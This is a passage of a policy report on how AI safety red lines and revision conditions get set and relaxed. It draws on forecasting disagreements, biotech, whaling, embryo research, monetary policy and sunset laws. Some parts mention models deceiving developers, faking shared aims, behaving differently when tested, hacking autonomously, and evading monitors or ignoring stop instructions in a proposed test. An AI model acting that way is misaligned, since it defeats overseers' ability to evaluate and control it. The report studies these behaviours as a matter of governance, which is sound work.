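The question about METR did most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a worried participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points because the worried participant's estimate would rise sharply. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined forecast gave a 22 percent chance that METR would find them, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points (0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2). The best crux is therefore expected to close the gap by about one point. On the study's own logarithmic measure, it closes about 5 percent of the disagreement.

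One reason the effect is so small is that someone who starts at 0.1 percent can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever rising above 1 percent, or their present estimate would already be higher. Another is that much of the dispute concerns what happens after 2030. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population, over the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent.

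The groups also trusted different people. The worried group would have become far less worried if the named safety researchers had done so, while the median sceptic's view wouldn't have changed. Of all the cruxes, this one would push the two sides furthest apart.

People's statements about what would change their minds also shifted when they spent longer on them. When the worried participants spent ten minutes on a question about two escalating AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if these happened was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on it, the median fell to 17 percent, lower than the estimate they started with. Researchers should probably take time to reconsider a revision condition before publishing it.

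Adversarial collaborations in other fields also rarely end with one side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of participating scholars said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### What has happened since

At least one of the questions, the mathematical one, now looks settled. It asked whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, also with AI. A panel was supposed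 to make the formal ruling, but the answer is yes. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the worried group had, and neither group had expected it to change their view of the risk much.

The question about disabling a power-seeking model is less clear. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking without human direction, which fits the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But OpenAI responded by stopping some research jobs and pausing training, and it is debatable whether this counts as an attempt to "disable or destroy" a model. The break-in doesn't settle the question about METR either, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

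In the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that then occurred. These misses are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' timelines, but they don't show that the worried group is right about catastrophe. In the 2023 project, both groups already gave about a 90 percent chance to AI outperforming people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100.

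### Promises nobody made

Few people wrote down in 2020 what would alarm them about AI. Under a proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments", AI companies would now do what they would have promised then. One suggested trigger is a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this, so supporters of the proposal want companies to pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies adopt them.

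The proposal addresses a real problem, since people get used to each new ability and stop finding it alarming. But anyone who writes the list today knows what models went on to do and can pick triggers that have already been met, much as a drug researcher could choose the main outcome after seeing the data. The list is also likely to omit promises to worry less. For example, a worried person in 2020 might have agreed to relax if AIs that could hold a conversation mostly did as they were told.

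In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk if AI solved a Millennium problem in mathematics and if it didn't. The median worried participant put the risk slightly lower if it did, and the median sceptic's two estimates barely differed. These answers are a rare check on hindsight, which makes it easy to imagine that anyone in 2023 would have treated such a solution as a reason to stop. They were ten-minute answers from 22 people, but they are better evidence of what people thought in 2023 than any later reconstruction.

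A fairer version would use only warning signs that somebody published at the time, and include those that haven't appeared and those that would have been reasons to relax. It would also let people explain what they have learned since. Someone might have assumed in 2020 that a model able to deceive its developers could also escape them, and have changed their mind for good reasons. People who published a warning sign and now ignore it should explain why, while everyone else can be asked for a commitment about the future.

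### Two statements

Imagine that an outside laboratory writes 500 unpublished tasks in which a model can finish its job only by evading a monitor or ignoring an instruction to stop. The laboratory first shows that its method catches at least nine in ten models that someone has trained to misbehave and hide it. It then tests the best models that three companies are selling at the end of 2026, and tests their much more capable successors by 31 December 2028. The result is a yes if the successors from at least two companies misbehave more often than the older models, by more than chance would explain. A worried researcher could write:

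> I think there is a 40 percent chance that AI will kill most people by 2060, and a 50 percent chance that this test will come out yes. If it does, I will raise my estimate to 48 percent. If it comes out no, I will lower it to 32 percent and announce this by the end of January 2029. I will not say that the models were too weak for the result to count.

A sceptic could answer:

> I think there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill most people by 2060, and a 20 percent chance that this test will come out yes. If it does, I will raise my estimate to 3 percent and announce this by the end of January 2029. If it comes out no, I will lower it to 0.5 percent. I will not dismiss the misbehaviour as rare or only human.

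The figures are invented, but each set is consistent: 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 32 = 40, and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. By the method used for the METR question, the test should narrow the gap from 39 points to 36 on average.

The statements also show more exactly where the two people disagree. Both sets of numbers imply that the test would come out yes in 60 percent of the futures that end in catastrophe (0.48 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 for the researcher, 0.03 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01 for the sceptic). The disagreement is about the futures that turn out well, where the researcher expects a yes in 43 percent and the sceptic in 20 percent. They could start to narrow that difference now by checking how often past models have behaved worse than the ones they replaced.

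## When have other fields relaxed a red line on evidence?

In four well-known cases from other fields, people had to decide what to do about a red line once the evidence came in. The cases concern recombinant DNA, commercial whaling, research on human embryos, and a Bank of England promise not to raise interest rates. They turned out very differently, and four cases can't show how often such lines are relaxed for good reasons.

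### Recombinant DNA: ending the pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

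In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into them. The letter asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been "better evaluated" or until there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading (quoted in Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

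This was a revision condition, but the letter didn't specify how much evaluation would be enough or who would judge. In practice, about 150 scientists decided at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They had not measured the hazards, and their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) says that evaluating them had proved extremely difficult. They had made more progress on the other half of the condition. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", or working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group designed a safer virus on paper overnight.

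The conference voted to resume most experiments with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The more dangerous ones required the weakened organisms, which nobody had finished building yet, and a few were postponed indefinitely. The statement called its risk categories "interim assignments which will need to be revised upward or downward".

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that only four or five people voted against the statement. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to end the pause without such rigid categories. Joshua Lederberg feared that legislators would turn the categories into law. The virologist Andrew Lewis had wanted stricter conditions for animal viruses. The activist group Science for the People asked the conference to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, arguing in *Gene Implantation* that the benefits would be worth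 as much in 25 years as in 20. Patients who needed a treatment in the meantime would disagree, but the group at least stated how long a delay it thought was acceptable.

### Recombinant DNA: relaxing the rules

In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued guidelines that assigned each type of experiment one of four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good practice, P3 required a laboratory with inward airflow, and P4 required airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1, the lowest, used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 used a weakened version of K-12, and only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

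Some critics doubted that anyone could enforce the guidelines. The guidelines required insect control at every level, but a Harvard biologist complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) of working in an old building overrun by ants nobody could get rid of.

Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, thought the recombinant DNA guidelines needed revision within six months. They included a promise of frequent revision but no procedure for it. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he describes them as "practically frozen" for two and a half years. His staff had to invent a procedure while members of Congress drafted laws and opponents sued the NIH.

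The most important evidence concerned K-12, the E. coli strain that scientists used in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies. In June 1977, experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had answered the 1974 letter by asking for tighter restrictions, had reached a similar conclusion that spring after working on weakened strains.

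Some of this evidence had already come up at Asilomar, where two British scientists presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, but the conference moved too fast to consider them properly. Fredrickson later regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not brought in more experts on infection. Had they done so, the first rules might have been looser.

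To measure the danger more directly, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. Opponents sued to stop the experiment, but a federal court refused to block it in March 1978. The results, published in 1979, showed that live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect the mice, though some preparations containing two joined copies of the DNA did when injected. Supporters of looser rules emphasised the first finding, and critics emphasised the second.

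By then the NIH had already relaxed the guidelines, after a public hearing and 170 written responses. The first revision, in December 1978, also introduced a procedure for later ones. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the responsible official then published a decision. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with backgrounds in fields such as law, ethics and public health. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main steps that followed:

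| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and none required for those with the lowest potential hazard |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers need to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments with some other organisms |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
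| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Critics of the K-12 exemption argued in late 1979 that the NIH was acting without enough evidence. Weakened strains had survived in people for longer than expected, and nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the anaerobes that make up most of the gut's bacteria. The critics had a point, since the NIH adopted its formal plan for assessing the risks only in September 1979, nine months after it first relaxed the rules. But it had relaxed them in stages and could have stopped if a study had found a serious problem. By 1983, according to Talbot, laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

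In 1981, David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory.

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. He suggests that the main problem from 1976 to 1978 may have been the lack of a clear revision process, rather than the strictness of the first rules. He thinks proposals to change the rules could look like violations because the text included no process for revising them.

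### Whaling: a condition that bound nobody

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, an intergovernmental body, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Whalers had driven several species close to extinction, and the Commission's scientists often could not agree on how many whales were left. The decision committed the Commission, by 1990 at the latest, to make a "comprehensive assessment" of its effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the zero limits.

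The Commission's scientists completed assessments of only a few stocks by about that date, but they also developed a much better way to set catch limits. Its central formula gives no catch at all from a stock at or below 54 percent of its original size. Above that level, the limit is

3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

where P is the present number of whales, D is that number as a fraction of the original one, and μ is a measure of how quickly the stock can grow. For a stock of 20,000 whales at 70 percent of its original size, with μ at 0.02, the limit would be 192 whales a year (3 × 0.02 × 0.16 × 20,000), or just under 1 percent. At 60 percent of its original size, a stock of the same number would have a limit of 72.

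Nobody knows D, P or μ exactly, so the procedure calculates the limit for the range of values that fit the data and sets it slightly below the middle of the results. Poor data therefore tend to mean a smaller catch. If nobody does a new survey for eight years, the limit starts to shrink towards zero. This gives whalers a reason to pay for good surveys, just as a company that must rule out a danger has a reason to pay for a larger test. The scientists also tested the procedure in hundred-year computer simulations, including some in which past whalers had under-reported their catches.

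The scientific committee recommended the procedure unanimously. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure in principle the next year but would not use it until members had agreed on inspections and other controls. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006, and the zero limits are still in place.

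The demand for inspections was reasonable, because the formula relied on catch records and Russian scientists had revealed in the early 1990s that the Soviet fleet secretly killed well over 100,000 whales beyond those it reported. But no inspection system would have satisfied some governments. Australia had opposed all commercial whaling since 1979, after an inquiry that considered the ethics of killing whales as well as their numbers. In 2018 the Commission voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium and described the Commission's role as including the recovery of whale populations to pre-industrial levels, a far more demanding goal than 54 percent.

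The stated condition was therefore the real reason for only some members' votes. Governments that wanted to pause the hunt until scientists could manage it safely could vote for the same text as governments that wanted to end it. That helped them reach the required three-quarters majority in 1982. It also meant that when the science improved, more than a quarter of the members could keep the ban for reasons its text did not mention.

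Whaling nations felt cheated, though the Commission had promised only to assess the stocks and consider a change. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, which it could do because it had formally objected to the moratorium and so was not bound by it. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and also resumed commercial whaling. Countries that opposed whaling on principle should have told the whaling nations plainly that better counts would not change their vote. They may well be right to oppose whaling, and the moratorium probably saved many whales.

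### The 14-day rule: untested for decades

After Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in 1978, governments had to decide what scientists could do with human embryos outside the body. An American ethics board suggested a 14-day limit in 1979. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended making it a crime to keep a research embryo alive for longer, and Parliament enacted the limit in 1990. At least a dozen countries eventually adopted similar laws.

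At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears where the body will form. Around then the embryo also loses its ability to split into twins, so some people regard this as the start of an individual. The embryo has no nervous system yet. Warnock also saw the number as partly a practical choice, because the public needed a clear limit that was easy to enforce, and anyone can count 14 days. Three of her committee's sixteen members opposed research on embryos at any age. The rule allowed researchers to work and assured their opponents that the work would stop at a definite point.

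The law included no revision condition, but for more than 25 years it hardly needed one, because researchers struggled to keep embryos alive for much longer than a week. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported growing them for 12 or 13 days and then stopping because of the rule.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, revised them that year but kept its ban on growing human embryos past 14 days. In May 2021 it removed the ban, though it did not approve the research outright. It called for public discussion and advised that a specialised review could consider individual proposals in countries where the law allowed them and the public broadly supported them. Critics objected that the society had removed a limit without setting a new one.

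The biological facts behind the 14-day limit had not changed, but scientists had learned that they could probably grow embryos past it, and that studying embryos in the third and fourth weeks might help them understand miscarriage and birth defects. Evidence of larger benefits was relevant if the rule was a compromise between respect for embryos and the benefits of research, but it was no reason to change the rule if it expressed a belief that embryos older than 14 days must never be used for research. Warnock's committee had offered elements of both justifications, so people on either side in 2021 could claim to be following its reasoning.

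The society's members also had an interest in the result, since many of them do this kind of work. But the society could not change any country's law, so researchers who want to go beyond a legal limit have to persuade lawmakers, who have less to gain. In Britain, for example, the fertility regulator recommended a new limit of 28 days in November 2024, but only Parliament can adopt it.

### Forward guidance: a number that arrived early

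On 7 August 2013, the Bank of England promised not to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. It was 7.8 percent at the time, and the British economy was recovering slowly from the financial crisis. The Bank wanted businesses and households to borrow and spend without fearing an early rise. The promise would lapse sooner if any of three things happened:

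- The Bank's monetary policy committee thought inflation would probably be 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months' time.
- People's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer under control.
- The Bank's financial policy committee judged that low rates seriously threatened financial stability and that regulators had no other way to contain the threat.

The first exception set a numerical threshold, but for the Bank's own forecast. The second depended on the committee's judgement, and the third gave the decision to a different committee. Martin Weale, one of the nine members who set interest rates, wanted the first exception to use a shorter forecast horizon.

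None of the exceptions came into play, but unemployment fell much faster than the Bank had expected:

| Date of announcement | Latest unemployment rate | What the Bank did or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2013 | 7.8% | Expected 7% in about the third quarter of 2016 |
| 13 November 2013 | 7.6% | Expected 7% in about the third quarter of 2015 |
| 22 January 2014 | 7.1% | No change in policy |
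| 12 February 2014 | 7.1% | Replaced the 7% guidance |
| 16 April 2014 | 6.9% | Kept the interest rate at 0.5% |

The rate fell below 7 percent about two and a half years earlier than first forecast. The Bank had expected workers to become more productive as the economy recovered, so that firms could produce more without hiring many people. Productivity hardly grew, so firms hired more people instead.

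The Bank had said that it would reconsider interest rates at 7 percent, but would not necessarily raise them. It kept its word. Its next change was a cut in 2016, and it did not raise rates until November 2017. Its new guidance of February 2014 was based on spare capacity, or how much more the economy could produce without pushing up inflation. The Bank estimated this at 1 to 1.5 percent of national income and said that rates would rise only gradually.

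Spare capacity was closer to what the Bank cared about, but nobody can observe it and economists disagree about how to estimate it, whereas anyone could look up the unemployment rate. The Bank had replaced a poor measure that outsiders could check with a better one that they couldn't, as Anthropic did when it stopped using prespecified evaluations. Critics thought the Bank had become hard to interpret, and in June 2014 the Labour MP Pat McFadden compared it to an "unreliable boyfriend". Even so, critics could see exactly how wrong the forecast had been, because the Bank had published a number and a date.

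### What made the difference

| Rule | Condition stated in advance? | Condition met? | Rule changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: 1974 pause | Yes, but vague: hazards better evaluated, or ways to contain them | Partly; containment improved more than knowledge of the hazards | Yes, in 1975, by a conference of scientists |
| Recombinant DNA: 1976 guidelines | No, only a promise of frequent revision | Does not apply; experts agreed that the main strain was harmless | Yes, in stages from December 1978, by the NIH |
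| Whaling | Only a promise to assess stocks by 1990 and consider a change | Partly; a few assessments on time, and an agreed method for setting catches soon after | No |
| 14-day rule | No | Does not apply | In the stem-cell society's guidelines, in 2021; not in British law |
| Forward guidance | Yes: 7% unemployment, with three exceptions | Yes, by April 2014 | Yes, two months before the figures showed it |

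Agreement about the reason for the rule mattered more in these cases than the quality of the written condition. The NIH relaxed guidelines that had no condition, while the whaling ban stayed in place after the work specified in its text was done. Most participants in the DNA dispute were worried about infection, though some objected to genetic engineering more generally, so evidence about infection could settle a large part of the dispute. Whaling governments and their opponents had no such shared question. Before a company and its critics negotiate a revision condition, each should therefore ask the other whether meeting it would change their position.

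Decision-making rules also affected how easily a red line could be relaxed. An NIH official could relax the guidelines after an advisory vote, but relaxing the whaling ban takes a three-quarters majority. A demanding voting rule stops people from dropping a restriction because they find it inconvenient, but it can also keep the restriction in place after the stated reason for it has gone. Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence can expect the same problem, because governments that dislike the technology for other reasons could block any change.

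For decades, people cited the 14-day rule for growing human embryos in the lab as proof that scientists could respect a limit, although for most of that time scientists couldn't keep embryos alive that long. Researchers did stop at 13 days in 2016, which is better evidence, but the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its ban five years later. Likewise, an AI company earns little credit for keeping a red line that its models are nowhere near.

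### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The recombinant DNA case is the most encouraging of the four, but its central evidence has no close equivalent in AI. K-12 was a single strain that laboratories had used for decades, and a finding about it in 1977 still held in 1981. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a finding that one model is harmless may be out of date before a committee can discuss it. Models can also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which bacteria can't do.

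The NIH paid for the research, and scientists who ignored its rules could lose their grants. AI companies, by contrast, raise their own money and run most of the decisive tests. In the Bank of England's case, Britain's statistics office produced the unemployment figures, which is one reason nobody accused the Bank of adjusting the measure to suit its policy.

The cases also differ in how easily a mistake can be corrected. The Bank could have raised rates the following month if it had kept them low for too long, and the whaling procedure can lower a catch limit when a new survey finds fewer whales. A company can sometimes restore safeguards it has relaxed, but not for a model whose weights it has published.

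## What do sunset clauses and scheduled reviews do?

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it, so the rule's supporters have to win approval for it again. If the whaling moratorium had included an expiry date, the three-quarters majority would have been required of its supporters rather than its opponents, and in 2018 the supporters had only about 60 percent of the votes.

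Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts, but that this matters a great deal because passing any law is hard. Elbridge Gerry made the same point when the first US Congress debated whether a tax on imports should expire. He argued that if it didn't, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

### Banning or licensing for a year

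Suppose a government doesn't know whether AI agents can safely change the settings of an electricity grid without human approval. It could ban or license the practice for 12 months.

| | 12-month ban | 12-month licence |
|---|---|---|
| During the year | Nobody may use agents this way | Licensed companies may |
| If nobody acts by the end | Anyone may | Everyone must stop |
| Who has to persuade the government | People who think it is dangerous | Companies that want to continue |
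| Evidence from the year | Simulations and experience abroad | How the agents perform on a real grid |

If a divided legislature has only a 30 percent chance of passing a bill on the subject before the deadline, the ban has a 70 percent chance of expiring, and so does the licence. Deadlock would make the agents legal if they had been banned and illegal if they had been licensed, whatever anyone had learned about them.

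The licence exposes the public to the danger for a year, even though it looks safer. It may also be hard to end, because by the twelfth month the grid companies may have let their night-shift operators go, and a minister who allowed the licence to expire would risk blackouts.

The invented company at the start of this report put an expiry date on its permission to sell a model when it wrote that a test result lapses after six months. If it forgets to test again, it has to stop selling the model. An expiry date on its promise not to release network-breaking models would instead let the company escape the promise by waiting.

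### What happened to laws with expiry dates

In 1994, Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September. Without the sunset clause, opponents would have had to pass a repeal, which would probably have failed in a Senate that had just voted for an extension.

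The law also required the attorney general to study the ban's effect on violent crime and drug trafficking. In 2004, researchers led by the criminologist Christopher Koper reported to the Justice Department that criminals were using the banned weapons less, but could not clearly credit the ban with any fall in gun violence. They thought it was still too early for a firm verdict after nearly ten years, because people could still legally own and sell the millions of large magazines made before the ban. Under the law, the ban would expire on the set date whatever the study found.

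The surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lasted much longer. Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new expiry dates. One of the two let investigators demand business records. Congress extended it four times between December 2009 and May 2011, while the government secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Most of the public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about it.

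Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act expired on 1 June 2015. Congress restored it the next day but ended the bulk collection of phone records. It expired again in March 2020, and the two houses could not agree on a renewal. The 2015 deadline gave reformers a chance to bargain over the phone records programme, but the programme had become public through a leak, not through any of the earlier deadlines.

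US states have used sunsets more systematically than Congress. Since 1976, most have passed laws that close agencies or licensing boards on a set date unless the legislature renews them, usually after a review by auditors or legislative staff. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counted 505 recent reviews in 11 states. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards or laws reviewed, or 21 percent. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many small committees. In the other ten states, legislatures ended 11 percent.

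Texas has one of the oldest sunset review programmes. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 percent) and abolished another 54 while moving or merging their work. The legislature closed the Texas Lottery Commission in 2025 by declining to pass a bill to continue it, but another department now runs the lottery.

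Reviews have changed agencies more often than they have closed them. The commission reports that 80 percent of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law, and estimates that the state has gained $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. Baugus and Bose cite a study that found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. They suggest that wasteful states may have been more likely to adopt the laws and then reduced their spending to the level of other states, which would hide a real saving.

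Reviews also take hundreds or thousands of staff hours. A survey published in 1990 found that twelve states had given them up, citing the cost, heavy lobbying, low public participation and the small number of agencies closed.

Legislators also can't credibly threaten to close an agency that everybody needs. When a bill to continue the Texas transport department failed in 2009, the legislature had to hold a special session to keep it going, according to the Texas Comptroller. Texas now exempts many bodies from abolition. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025) notes that nine of the 12 bodies in the latest round faced a scheduled review without a sunset.

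### Do temporary laws lead to better decisions?

The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force legislators to reconsider the army regularly and vote in front of their constituents, while the opposition would use each vote to warn the public. Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognised risks, because legislators can act before they understand the risk well, knowing they will return to the question with more information.

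Gersen also sees a weakness in Hamilton's argument. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then pay less attention when they renew it, so a bad policy could last just as long. Kysar (2011) is more critical, arguing in *Lasting legislation* that sunsets lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. Expiry dates also give legislators a regular chance to extract concessions from anyone who depends on a renewal. An AI company whose licence came up for renewal every year would have a strong reason to keep legislators friendly, whatever its safety record.

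Another common argument is that sunsets help opponents compromise, since the losing side knows it will get another chance. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites a study of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress, in which 13 percent of the temporary bills passed, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. But temporary bills may differ in other ways. For example, many spending measures are temporary, and Congress can hardly refuse to pass them.

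In an experiment by Underhill and Ayres, 1,639 American adults read a proposed law with or without a sunset clause. The clause did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but had no such effect on conservatives reading liberal ones. In a dispute over AI, the other side may not value a sunset clause offered as a concession.

### Provisional bans in trade law

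A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement deals directly with restrictions that governments adopt before the evidence is in. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, in force since 1995, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. A government normally needs scientific evidence for such a rule, because it could otherwise invent a health scare to keep out foreign goods. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient, and it has four conditions:

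1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient to assess the risk.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

Japan failed to meet these conditions in a dispute with the United States over the codling moth, a fruit pest. Japan allowed imports of certain fruit only after exporters had shown that their fumigation killed the moth, and it required separate tests for each variety, even if the treatment had already worked on another variety of the same fruit. The United States argued that the variety made no difference.

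The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan in February 1999. Japan had collected some information since 1995, but not on the central question of whether fumigation works differently on different varieties. The judges said that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances of the case, including how hard the information is to get. They thought this information would be relatively easy to collect, so four years was too long. Japan dropped the requirement at the end of 1999.

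In a later dispute about a bacterial disease of apples, the Appellate Body narrowed the exception. It held in 2003 that insufficient evidence is different from scientific uncertainty. If plenty of good research points to a very small risk, a government can't keep a provisional ban merely because scientists aren't completely certain.

Under a similar rule for AI, a government could restrict a use before anyone had proved it dangerous, but would then have to investigate the danger it had cited. The weak point of Article 5.7 is that it has no fixed deadline, so a government can delay until another member complains and a tribunal decides it has waited too long. The moth case took almost two years from the first formal complaint to the final ruling, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

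### Scheduled reviews of AI rules

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies on reviews instead of expiry dates. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but both lists stay as they are if nobody acts. Changing the bans takes new legislation. The Commission itself can change the high-risk list, but it may remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. This is a revision condition, although the Commission decides whether it has been met.

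Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission must update this threshold when necessary, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient, but the Act sets no date for doing so.

A threshold like this becomes looser over time if nobody changes it. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year. After two years, a developer could use about a ninth of 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as one that had needed the full amount, and the new model would fall below the threshold. A review may therefore have to lower the threshold just to keep the rule as strict as it was. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford to exceed the threshold, and they may ask the Commission to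 raise it.

The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This reverses the usual sunset clause, because opponents have to act to end the power.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are also reviews without an expiry. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must report any noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described last time and any goals it has missed. If it began using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, it must say whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. It must also publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days, which may be before the next report is due. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were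 right.

These are good questions to ask on a schedule, but no permission depends on the answers. If a report is late, Anthropic has broken its policy but can keep selling its models. The company could turn the schedule into a sunset clause by promising to withdraw any model that a current Risk Report doesn't cover. It would then lose sales if it missed a deadline, though customers who depended on the model would probably resist the withdrawal, as Texans would have resisted losing their transport department.

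In June 2026, members of the US Congress from both parties published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the time limit would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue". A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

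The draft would also make large developers publish safety frameworks and submit to outside audits. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that these duties would expire after three years as well. If Congress then did nothing, AI companies would lose their protection from state laws and the public would lose the federal audits. Both sides would need a new bill to keep what they valued, which might encourage them to bargain. But during those three years, states could not respond to a new danger in how companies develop models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigned against the measure, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

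Congress has since moved away from this idea. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. The July version of one of them, Trahan's FRONTIER Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). That threshold is ten times the European one and would need updating for the same reasons.

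### Pairing a date with a question

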